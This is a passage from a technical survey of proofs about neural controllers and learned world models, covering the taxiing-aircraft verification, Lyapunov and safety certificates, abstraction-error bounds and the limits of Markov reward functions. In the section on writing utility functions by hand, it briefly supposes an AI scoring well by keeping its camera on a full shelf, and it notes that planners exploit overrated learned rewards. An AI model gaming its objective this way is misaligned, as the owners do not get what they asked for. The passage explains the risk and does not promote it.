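If the aircraft is 2 metres to one side of the centreline and parallel to the runway, a perfect estimate gives a steering angle of −1.48 degrees. This turns the nose back towards the centreline at about 1.5 degrees per second.

The input splitting that worked for the collision-avoidance networks is infeasible here. With 128 pixels, splitting each pixel's range once gives 2¹²⁸ regions, and almost all of them contain only images that look nothing like a runway.

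Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce images that resemble the training images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the two. This generator takes *p*, *θ* and two latent variables, numbers with no assigned meaning that account for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall. The team trained on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verifiers at the time needed plain ReLU networks, so the team trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the generator's images.

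Feeding the generator's output into the controller gives a single network with four inputs: *p*, *θ* and the two latent variables. The pixels become intermediate values inside this network, so the verifier can bound them like any others.

### Following the aircraft from cell to cell

The proof works as follows:

1. Divide all positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and all heading errors up to 30 degrees into a grid of 128 by 128 cells.
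2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables.
3. Insert these extremes into the equations of motion, *p*′ = *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ* and *θ*′ = *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*, where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the time step and *L* the distance between the front and back wheels. This gives a box that contains every possible next state.
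4. Record every cell that overlaps the box as a possible successor.

The result is a finite map of which cells can lead to which. It may include moves that the aircraft cannot make, but it omits none that the equations and the generator allow. Since step 2 includes every latent value each time, the map covers scenery that changes arbitrarily from one image to the next.

To check safety, the verifier marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, 10 metres from the centre. It then marks any cell with a marked successor and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are safe. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. The method could not prove some cells near the edge safe, and many of them are unsafe. An aircraft 9.5 metres from the centre and pointing 20 degrees outwards crosses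 the edge in about a third of a second, too soon to turn it.

To check the other property, convergence, the verifier starts with all cells within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line and repeatedly replaces them with their successors. The set shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the controller brings the aircraft close to the centre line and keeps it there. An aircraft that starts at the very edge of the runway and points outwards will still leave the runway briefly first.

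### Whether the generated images cover the real ones

Both guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. To find out how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to search for the generator's closest match to each training image at the same position and heading. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, with a distance of 1 for turning one white pixel black. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance.

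This measure exposed a fault in another version of the generator, which seemed to produce only views from positions between two dashes of the centre line. In the version used for the proof, the worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

Recall helps in choosing between generators, but it does not extend the proof. If a camera image lies at distance 0.5 from the nearest generated one, the proof does not cover it, and the controller might react to it differently. A stronger proof would include every image within some distance of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues planned to combine the two kinds of variation. The training images are also a narrow standard, because they came from a simulator and one stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work.

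After a first round of verification, the team also restricted the proof to latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8, which is 64% of the area the generator was trained on. Values near the original limits of −1 and 1 often produced images with visible defects. The restriction is reasonable, because a real runway never looks like a defective image, and recall hardly changed. But it shows how much the guarantee depends on people's judgement of which images are realistic.

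### Tighter bounds and larger generators

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) traced the looseness of the original method to two sources. One is that it bounds the steering angle for a whole cell without tracking which state produced which angle, so it may combine the rightmost position in a cell with the steering meant for the leftmost. Interval bounds had the same problem with *x* and −*x* in the two-unit network. The remedy is to analyse the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together.

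The other source is rounding to whole cells, which enlarges the set after every step. Cai and colleagues reduced this effect by chaining several steps into one large network and rounding only the final result. With two steps at a time, the set around the centre line shrank to 240 cells, compared with 661 for the original method. (In their rerun, the original method converged after 22 seconds, not 16.) With chaining, they could also prove the safety of a less thoroughly trained controller, which the original method could not do. The computation took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for single steps.

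They then applied the method to a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead. The grid has 10,000 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. The table gives the number of cells in each category.

| Image network | Control updates per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step at a time | Two steps | Three steps | Undecided after three-step analysis |
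|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional | 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer | 10 | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

At 20 updates per second, single-step analysis could not prove safety even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one update, but that takes it into the next cell, and after rounding the analysis treats it as if it could be anywhere in that cell. After about 100 updates, or five seconds, the analysis includes states in which the car may have reached the obstacle. Running the controller at a lower rate makes the proof much easier but the car slightly less safe, so an engineer who optimises for provability could choose the less safe design.

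The braking proof also covers little more than one appearance of the scene at each distance. The generator draws its four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the proof lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall in that range in about four draws out of a billion. Cai and colleagues note that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

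Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks from the 2026 verification competition that grew out of this work. One tests image generators with 500,000 to 68 million weights. The generator takes a distance as input and draws a vehicle at that distance, and its discriminator estimates the distance from the resulting image. The verifier has to prove that the two distances roughly agree for a small range of inputs. This checks part of the verifier's world model, but the discriminator is also a learned network, trained alongside the generator, so the check would miss an error that both share.

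The other benchmark reuses the taxiing network to test whether its output always stays within a stated margin of a much simpler linear model. If so, an engineer can use the linear model in later proofs and add the margin. Such a margin can be proved because both models are fully written down. A real runway is not, so the same kind of proof can't establish how closely a generator matches it.

### Lyapunov functions

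Following every cell is feasible for two state variables but not for many more. A certificate can avoid this problem by reducing a claim about all future time to a condition on single steps. The classic example for stability, the Lyapunov function, works like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. If the height falls at every step, we can conclude that the ball ends up at the bottom without calculating its path.

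Let *x** be the target state, such as a drone hovering at the right place. A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number that is 0 at *x** and positive everywhere else. The decrease condition is

*V*(*x*ₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − *κ*) *V*(*x*ₜ)

for some constant *κ* between 0 and 1. If it holds at every step, *V* shrinks at least as fast as (1 − *κ*)ᵗ and the system converges to *x**. A verifier usually proves the condition only inside a limited box of states. The guarantee then applies to starting states where *V* is below a threshold *ρ*, chosen so that all such states lie inside the box. Since *V* never rises, the system cannot escape from this region.

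Suppose *x* is a drone's height error in metres, between −1 and 1, and a learned model predicts the next error as

*x*′ = *x* + *u* + 0.2 ReLU(*x*).

Here *u* is the controller's correction, and the last term represents an updraught above the target height. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, and the candidate certificate is *V*(*x*) = |*x*|, which is the two-unit network ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With *κ* = 0.1, the question for the verifier is whether any *x* in the range makes

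|*x*′| − 0.9|*x*|

positive. This expression is itself a small ReLU network with one input, so an ordinary network verifier can answer.

With *k* = 0.2, the correction above the target cancels the updraught, so *x*′ = *x* and the expression equals 0.1*x*. The verifier returns the worst counterexample, *x* = 1. Raising *k* to 0.5 gives *x*′ = 0.7*x* above the target and *x*′ = 0.5*x* below it. In both cases |*x*′| is less than 0.9|*x*|, so the certificate is valid. It guarantees that the error is below a centimetre after 44 steps.

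### A learner and a verifier take turns

In practice, a training algorithm called the learner makes such adjustments automatically. It proposes a controller and a certificate, both usually neural networks, and the verifier searches for a state that violates the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner trains on it and tries again. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this method, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, and a tool for it named FOSSIL. The learner does not need to be reliable, because the method accepts only a candidate that passes the verifier.

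Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used this method for quadrotors, drones with four rotors, in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They simulated the equations of motion and trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and the control inputs. Because the dynamics, the controller and the certificate were all built from ReLU-like units, standard optimisation software could check the decrease condition exactly.

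A simplified quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six state variables: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each. Dai and colleagues proved the Lyapunov conditions for positions up to 0.75 metres from the target, tilts up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 metres per second in each direction. This took about a day. For a full quadrotor with 12 state variables, training on counterexamples had not succeeded after five days. They suspect that fitting the known counterexamples created new violations elsewhere. Directly reducing the worst violation at each training step instead took about 66 hours.

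A learner can also satisfy the conditions with a *V* that is large almost everywhere. Almost no starting state then lies below the threshold *ρ*, so the guarantee applies to practically nothing. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards a large region. They also train on bounds for whole boxes of states instead of single counterexamples, as in certified training for image classifiers, and split the difficult boxes.

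For the six-variable quadrotor, this cut the verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the guaranteed region 16 times larger than in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). In a harder version, where the controller has to estimate the state from incomplete measurements, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region grew 164-fold. Both studies used the known equations of motion, so errors in learned dynamics don't affect their proofs.

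The competition's quadrotor benchmark uses the same training method but replaces the equations with a shallow ReLU network, so that verifiers do not have to handle sines and cosines. The network to be verified has only 275 weights and six inputs. Each of the 80 questions concerns a randomly chosen ring of states in which *V* lies between two values. A proof for one ring establishes stability only if other proofs cover the rest of the region.

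### Certificates for staying safe

A drone that converges to its target may still hit something on the way. The warehouse robot's safety certificate was a list of states that its policy never leaves. With continuous states, a network *V* can define such a list as all states where *V*(*x*) ≤ 0. If *h*(*x*) ≤ 0 means that a state is acceptable, the verifier has to prove two statements for every *x*:

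- if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *h*(*x*) ≤ 0;
- if *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, then *V*(*x*′) ≤ 0, where *x*′ is the next state.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), Yang, Hu and colleagues found such certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. These tasks became the competition's cersyve (certificate synthesis and verification) benchmark. A verified *V* can also serve as the gate in a design like Ammann's, letting an untrusted controller act as long as its next state stays on the list.

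In the most realistic task, a robot dog has to avoid an obstacle. Yang and colleagues had no equations for how the dog moves under its neural controller, so they trained a network on recorded movements. The final proof took about five minutes, and the verified set contained 87% of the states that appeared safe when followed for 100 steps. Other researchers had used an earlier, unverified network as a safety filter on a real robot dog. That network classified a state as safe even though the robot then came too close to the obstacle.

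The other tasks show the drawbacks of requiring a proof. For a robot arm with six state variables, the verifier rejected 14 candidates before accepting one, which covered only 40% of the safe states. In some experiments the safe set shrank until it was empty. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) proves that quadrotors with learned dynamics avoid obstacles for a fixed number of steps, which is a weaker guarantee.

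### Random dynamics

Wind and sensor noise make the next state random, so *V* may rise on some steps whatever the controller does. The usual solution is to require only that the expected next value of *V* never exceed its present value, which makes *V* a supermartingale. If *V* is also never negative, Ville's inequality says that the probability of it ever reaching a level *c* is at most its starting value divided by *c*.

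Suppose each step halves the drone's height error *x* with probability 0.9, but a gust doubles it with probability 0.1. For *V* = |*x*|, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0.5|*x*| + 0.1 × 2|*x*| = 0.65|*x*|, so *V* is a supermartingale. If the drone starts with an error of 0.1 metres and crashes at 1 metre, the probability of a crash is at most 0.1. The certificate *V* = |*x*|³ also falls in expectation, by about 9% per step, and tightens the bound to 0.001. The true probability is about 0.00015.

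Verification is harder than before because the verifier has to bound an average over all possible disturbances. If the disturbance has only two possible outcomes, the verifier can add two weighted copies of the network. If the noise is continuous, it can divide the range into small intervals and use the worst value in each.

The proof also depends on the assumed probabilities. If gusts actually occurred on 40% of steps, the drone would crash with a probability of about 0.2, although the certified upper bound was 0.001.

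### When the learned dynamics are slightly wrong

Deterministic learned dynamics have the same kind of gap. In the height example with *k* = 0.5, suppose the model's prediction can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres per step. The true next error is then at most 0.7|*x*| + 0.05, which is less than |*x*| only when |*x*| is above about 0.17. The drone still approaches the target, but the proof guarantees only that it ends up within about 17 centimetres of it, and inside that band *V* can rise.

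Dai and colleagues saw something similar with the full quadrotor. *V* always fell in simulations with the learned dynamics but sometimes rose in simulations with the original equations. The certificate was therefore invalid for the original equations, even though the drone reached its target in every simulation. The learned model's mean squared error was around 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for their simpler systems. A more accurate network would have been too large for the verifier, so they would have had no proof.

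For the six-variable quadrotor, the controller was simulated with the original equations from starting states in a slightly larger box than the verified one, and it reached the target in 9,996 of 10,000 runs. A standard linear controller succeeded in 8,078. These results are good evidence for the controller, but they come from testing, and the proof about the learned model does not explain the four failures.

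A proof can include the error by requiring the decrease condition to hold for every disturbance up to a fixed size. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for wind that accelerates a quadrotor sideways by up to 0.003 metres per second squared, about 0.03% of gravitational acceleration. A proof for stronger wind would probably cover a smaller region.

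The size of the error must still be established. If the original equations are known, a verifier can bound how far the network departs from them, as in the benchmark that compares the taxiing network with a linear model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned dynamics differ from those of real robots, but argue that this does not affect the benchmark, since the approximation can be treated as the system to be verified. That is fair for comparing verifiers, but for someone who wants to use the robot dog, the only evidence about the difference is recorded data, which can support only a statistical bound on the error, not a certain one.

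## Latent world models with measured error

The proofs about the quadrotor and the robot dog took the learned dynamics as given, so their guarantees do not cover errors in those dynamics. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) estimate the error from samples and include it in the guarantee. Their method needs no equations of motion, only a trained reinforcement learning (RL) policy and an environment or simulator to run it in.

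### A smaller copy of the environment

A model checker is a program that calculates whether a model satisfies a formula, or with what probability. It needs a finite model of manageable size, but a robot's positions and speeds vary continuously. Delgrange and colleagues therefore learn a latent space, a much smaller set of states that stand in for the real ones. A neural network called the encoder, written *ϕ*, turns each real state into a latent state, which is a short string of bits. Training also produces transition probabilities and rewards for the latent states, which make them a small Markov decision process like the four-state warehouse. The last product of training is a distilled policy, which imitates the original policy but receives only the latent state.

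The model checker then examines the distilled policy in the latent model. Its results do not apply to the original policy, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the distilled one. The method also assumes that the encoder never merges a state labelled "collision" with one that lacks this label. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by copying the labels into the bits of the latent state, which requires a reliable way to tell which real states are collisions.

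Ideally, the encoder would merge only bisimilar states. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards and each action leads from both to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. For example, the states in which a robot carries a red parcel and a blue parcel are bisimilar if colour affects nothing that happens later. Learned models rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers use a bisimulation distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and grows as the future behaviour of two states diverges.

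Nobody can compute this distance directly for an unknown continuous environment, but two averages limit how large it can be:

- The reward loss *L*ᵣ is the average difference between the real reward and the latent model's reward.
- The transition loss *L*ₚ is the average distance between the real probabilities of the next latent state and the model's probabilities.

In a finite latent space, the distance in *L*ₚ is the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of outcomes. If the forklift shortcut causes a collision with probability 0.05 and the model predicts 0.001, the distance is 0.049. Both averages are taken over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. Together they measure the abstraction error, which is how far the model's predictions differ from what the environment does.

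### The bound and the horizon

The bound uses a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps in the future counts only *γ*ᵗ times its face value. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted total if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the distilled policy. Let *Q̄* be the same quantity in the latent model. With rewards scaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

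average of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q̄*(*ϕ*(*s*), *a*)| ≤ (*L*ᵣ + *γK*ᵥ*L*ₚ) / (1 − *γ*),

where *K*ᵥ = min(|*R̄*\*| / (1 − *γ*), *K*ᵣ / (1 − *γK*ₚ)). Here |*R̄*\*| is the size of the largest expected reward in the latent model, while *K*ᵣ and *K*ₚ measure how sharply rewards and transitions differ between latent states. *K*ᵥ thus limits how much it can cost to end up in the wrong latent state.

For the discounted probability of reaching a labelled state, such as a collision, the right-hand side is simply *γL*ₚ / (1 − *γ*).

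With *γ* = 0.99, *K*ᵥ is at most 0.5/0.01 = 50, because no expected reward exceeds 1/2. If both losses are 0.001, the first bound is (0.001 + 0.99 × 50 × 0.001)/0.01 = 5.05, for totals that can range from −50 to 50, and the collision bound is 0.099. The table shows the same calculation for other discount factors.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*) | Range of possible totals | Bound on the total | Bound on the collision probability |
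|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −5 to 5 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | −50 to 50 | 5.05 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | −500 to 500 | 500.5 | 0.999 |

Over a horizon of 1,000 steps, a model error of only a thousandth per step makes the collision bound useless. The model and the environment can diverge at any step, so the risk accumulates, as in the bound (1 − *ε*)ⁿ for Guaranteed Safe AI. The bound for total reward grows even faster because an early divergence can affect all the rewards that follow.

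The advantage over (1 − *ε*)ⁿ is that engineers can measure the losses. They run the distilled policy and, at each step, subtract from 1 the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next. The average of these numbers is an upper estimate of *L*ₚ. By the paper's formula, it takes about 33,400 steps to determine this average to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. It takes about 82 million steps to determine the collision bound to within 0.02 at *γ* = 0.99, or three months for a robot that makes ten decisions per second. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so the real requirement is probably higher.

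The estimate also counts randomness in the environment as error. In the warehouse corridor, each attempt to move on succeeds with probability 0.9. A perfect model predicts this probability, but its measured loss is still 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If every step were like this, the collision bound at *γ* = 0.99 would be about 18, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

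### Measured losses

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulations, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. The latent models had between 512 and 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually scored about as well as the originals. The reward losses were low, but the transition losses mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. At *γ* = 0.99, transition losses in that range give collision bounds of about 20 to 59.

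A low transition loss would not have been enough either, because the encoder tends to collapse during training, sending nearly every real state to the same latent state. In one pole-balancing run, only two latent states remained in use. A model with a single latent state always predicts the next one correctly, but a policy that sees only this state cannot balance the pole. The remedy was to reward the encoder for using many latent states and to train more often on rarely seen ones.

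The 2021 method was "variational", meaning it trained the model to make the recorded runs probable, which does not necessarily reduce the losses in the bound. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced this objective with one based on the Wasserstein distance, which appears in the bound. Its latent models had 512 to 16,384 states and transition losses of 0.13 to 0.65, so the collision bounds were still about 13 to 64. Even the best model's loss would have to be roughly 130 times lower to bring the bound down to 0.1.

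The true abstraction error may be much smaller than these figures suggest. Merging states makes a predictable environment look random, because a robot that moves steadily through a large latent state stays in it on some steps and leaves it on others. The measured loss includes this apparent randomness. The distilled policies also score well, which suggests that the latent states retain most of what matters for the task. But this evidence comes from testing, and the proved bound does not rule out a large gap.

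Dividing the task is one way to shorten the horizon. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) train a separate policy and latent model for each type of room in a building. A planner then chooses a route using a map and the success probabilities from the latent models. Errors still add up along the route. If each of ten rooms has a success probability known to within 0.02, the probability of completing the route is known only to within 0.2.

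### The rarely visited shortcut

The losses are averages over visited states, so an error about the rarely used forklift shortcut barely affects them, just as it barely affected predictive accuracy. If the robot takes the shortcut on one step in a thousand, an error of 0.049 in the collision probability there adds only 0.000049 to *L*ₚ. The resulting bound is valid for the current policy, which seldom uses the shortcut and so seldom collides there, but it does not apply to a new policy that always takes the shortcut.

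Delgrange describes a failure in which an agent trained mostly in the main corridor uses a model that predicts a high reward and no collisions in the shortcut. The agent switches to the shortcut and meets forklifts that were rare in the data. Optimisation makes such failures likely, because a planner that searches for high rewards will also find places where the model overestimates them.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, calculate how far a policy can change before the old data stop supporting a guarantee. ("SPI" is safe policy improvement, which aims to ensure that a new policy is not substantially worse than the old one.) Let *D* be the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state. If *D* is less than 1/*γ* and some further conditions hold, the new policy's expected total from the starting state differs between model and environment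 by at most

AEL × (*L*ᵣ/*γ* + *K*ᵥ*L*ₚ) / (1/*D* − *γ*).

AEL is the average episode length under the old policy, and the losses also come from the old policy's data.

At *γ* = 0.99, *D* must stay below about 1.01, so one update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its current value. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability 0.001 would need over 600 updates to raise this to 0.5. If it collects new data after each update, the forklifts will probably appear in that data before the robot depends on the route. An action the old policy never takes stays at probability zero.

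The paper's main theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus an error term *ζ*. If rewards again lie between −1/2 and 1/2, then for 100-step episodes with *γ* = 0.99, *D* = 1.005, losses of 0.001 and an optimistic *K*ᵥ of 1, *ζ* is about 60. An update this small cannot raise the total by nearly that much, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement here, even with losses far below those measured in the earlier experiments.

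The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, follows the theory loosely. It modifies PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that discourages large policy changes but does not strictly prevent them. PPO's usual limit on these changes is 10% or 20% per update, well above 1%. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO and learned more accurate transitions than another method that trains a latent model.

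A small maze shows one reason why. It has two branches, one common and one rare, and an agent that always moves right gets the same reward in both. Moving up at the end of the common branch earns a large bonus, but doing so at the end of the rare branch brings a disastrous penalty. PPO's encoder merged the two end cells, so PPO's best option was to keep moving right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI kept the cells separate and earned about 8.

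In these tests, DeepSPI learned a world model but did not plan with it. A variant called DreamSPI relied most on its world model, training its policy on runs simulated by the model. It learned sensible behaviour in several games but had the lowest median score of the methods tested.

In a 2026 agenda, Delgrange argues that current estimates of the abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. Delgrange proposes that the agent instead update local error estimates as it learns, and that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data about it. If something new happened, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and a model checker would return any counterexamples. The model checker can show that the program violates the specification, but not that it describes the real corridor, so someone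 would still have to measure the program's error.

### Which goals an agent can learn with guarantees

The agenda also includes deriving reward functions from formal specifications, so that training and verification refer to the same goal. These specifications are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, a specification might be "eventually deliver the parcel and always avoid collisions". But Delgrange notes that learning to satisfy LTL goals is intractable in general.

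A tiny change in the environment can reverse a verification result. If a robot that runs forever has a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding at each step, it will eventually collide with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying "always avoid collisions" is 0. If the chance is exactly zero, that probability is 1. No finite amount of data can reliably distinguish the two cases.

Discounting removes this jump. If the chance of a collision is *p* per step, the discounted collision probability is *γp* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)). At *γ* = 0.99, this is zero for *p* = 0 and about one in ten million for *p* = 10⁻⁹, so a small error in the model causes only a small error in the answer. Delgrange recommends a discounted logic that keeps much of LTL's expressive power and is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that a learner with enough data can get within any chosen margin of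 the best result with high probability. The 2021 bounds cover two basic discounted goals, reaching a labelled state and reaching it while avoiding others.

However, discounting gives late failures little weight. At *γ* = 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen after 500 steps has a discounted probability of 0.007, although a warehouse owner would not consider this policy safe. A deadline, such as "no collision within 10,000 steps", gives every step equal weight and avoids the jump, but it requires a more accurate model.

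### Large video and latent-prediction models

The world models that attracted the most attention in 2025 and 2026 are far larger than these. Some generate video that responds to a user's or an agent's actions. Others, such as Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predict abstract features of the future instead of every pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that realistic video can conceal physical errors and that a compact latent state may omit a hazard. A model trained to predict only what its task requires can leave out facts that are relevant only to safety.

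Researchers have developed several kinds of safety check for learned world models. Calibration compares the model's uncertainty estimates with how often it is wrong. MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data, penalises plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain, but its guarantee assumes that the uncertainty estimate is never too low. SafeDreamer predicts safety costs as well as rewards and looks for plans with low predicted cost, so it relies on accurate cost predictions. Shielding blocks unsafe actions and can provide a guarantee, but like the gate in Ammann's design, it needs a correct model of the relevant hazards. Researchers also use benchmarks and simulated attacks, which are forms of testing rather than verification.

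Companies can also use a world model to test other AI systems in simulated situations. Wang and colleagues note that such tests are less useful if the simulator is not independent of the system under test. If both learned from the same data, they may be wrong about the same situations, and the test will not reveal those errors.

None of these checks gives a sound bound on how far a large video or latent-prediction model departs from reality, and no such bound appears to exist as of late 2026. Delgrange and colleagues' theorems allow large networks, but their other conditions are hard to meet at scale. A latent state with 100 binary features has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to enumerate. If the latent state is continuous, the bound requires limits on how sharply the model's predictions can change between nearby states. DeepSPI enforces these limits with specially constrained networks,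 which large models generally don't use. The measured losses would also apply only to policies close to the one that collected the data, but developers want a general world model to work for many agents and tasks.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says safety-critical systems must meet a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, and judges that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, or 34,000 years for a single robot, even if the trials were independent and the conditions perfectly representative.

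## Writing a utility function down

The proofs described so far used short specifications, such as staying on the runway or never colliding, rather than full utility functions. People can try to write a utility function by hand, train a program to learn one, or define one indirectly as whatever a person would conclude after long reflection.

### By hand

Whoever writes a utility function has to decide what it takes as input. In chess this is easy, because the rules fix the possible positions and which ones are wins. Suppose a company wants an AI to maximise the number of intact parcels in the world. If the function takes the AI's camera images as input, the programmers have to know what success looks like in every possible image. Parcels also stop counting once they leave the camera's view, so the AI could score well by keeping its camera pointed at a full shelf. The programmers could instead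 use the AI's internal estimate of the state of the world, which can include parcels out of view. But a learned model's internal states are unlabelled and may change as the AI learns.

Some alignment researchers conclude that agents with complex goals in complex environments have to learn their utility functions because writing them by hand is too difficult, though this has not been proved. If they are right, a verifier would have no formal statement to compare the learned function with, since people would be learning it because they cannot write down what they want. A planner that searches for high scores will also tend to find plans that the learned function overrates, just as it finds places where a learned world model is too optimistic.

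Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions at all. The argument uses theorems from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can respect certain common intuitions all at once. The simplest of these theorems involves four populations:

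1. A thousand people have excellent lives. Intuitively, some population like this is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.
2. The thousand become slightly happier, and a million people with lives barely worth living join them. This does not seem worse than population 1.
3. The same number of people all have equal lives, slightly better than those of the million. If the million is large enough, the gain in equality makes this seem at least as good as population 2.
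4. Everyone in population 3 becomes slightly happier. This is clearly better.

Population 4 is therefore better than population 1. But everyone in population 4 has a life barely worth living, so by the first intuition it is not better.

Learning the function from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because any function that assigns each population a number violates at least one of the four intuitions. Eckersley prefers to leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four comparisons must stay undecided, since any three would settle the fourth. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking violates at least one intuition, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

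Despite these theorems, a programmer can write down a consistent utility function by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley considers this irresponsible while people disagree so much. The theorems show that no consistent utility function will match everything people believe about populations. This matters for software that allocates doctors' time, which compares populations at least implicitly, but not for a delivery robot. An agent with undecided comparisons needs a rule for acting on them, such as asking a human.

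### What rewards for single steps cannot express

Reward functions in reinforcement learning are usually Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward function.

Suppose the delivery robot passes two pillars on every trip, and the owner wants it to pass both on the same side so that workers can predict its path. Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the rewards for passing the first pillar on the left or right, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ the rewards at the second. Whatever numbers the owner chooses,

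(*L*₁ + *L*₂) + (*R*₁ + *R*₂) = (*L*₁ + *R*₂) + (*R*₁ + *L*₂).

The left side adds the totals for the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The sums are equal, so at least one acceptable policy scores no higher than one of the unacceptable ones.

A utility function over whole trips avoids this difficulty because it can give 1 to trips that keep to one side and 0 to the rest. A reward function also works if the robot's state records which side of the first pillar it passed, but someone has to notice that this memory is needed, and adding it makes the model larger.

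Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks were inexpressible. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of a finite environment. One of their counterexamples, which matters less in practice, requires a reward function that prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses this case.

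*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies three classes of tasks in which most have no Markov reward function. The paper requires the function to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy and the function therefore has to rank flawed ones too. A reward function that only has to make one chosen policy the best always exists if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

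**Several objectives.** A single reward function can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. The instruction "deliver quickly, provided that the risk of collision stays below 1%" is not a weighted sum. The owner might approximate it by adding a collision penalty of 20 points to the earlier rewards of 10 for a delivery and −1 per move. With a 5% collision risk, the shortcut's expected total falls from 8.5 to 7.5, below the corridor's 7.89, so the robot takes the corridor. But if better lighting cuts the risk to 2%, the shortcut's total is 8.4, and the robot takes the shortcut even though the risk is still twice the limit.

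**Risk aversion.** Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this by applying a curve, such as the square root, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new reward function can reproduce such a curve for every possible sequence of steps. Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, but a Markov reward depends only on the current step.

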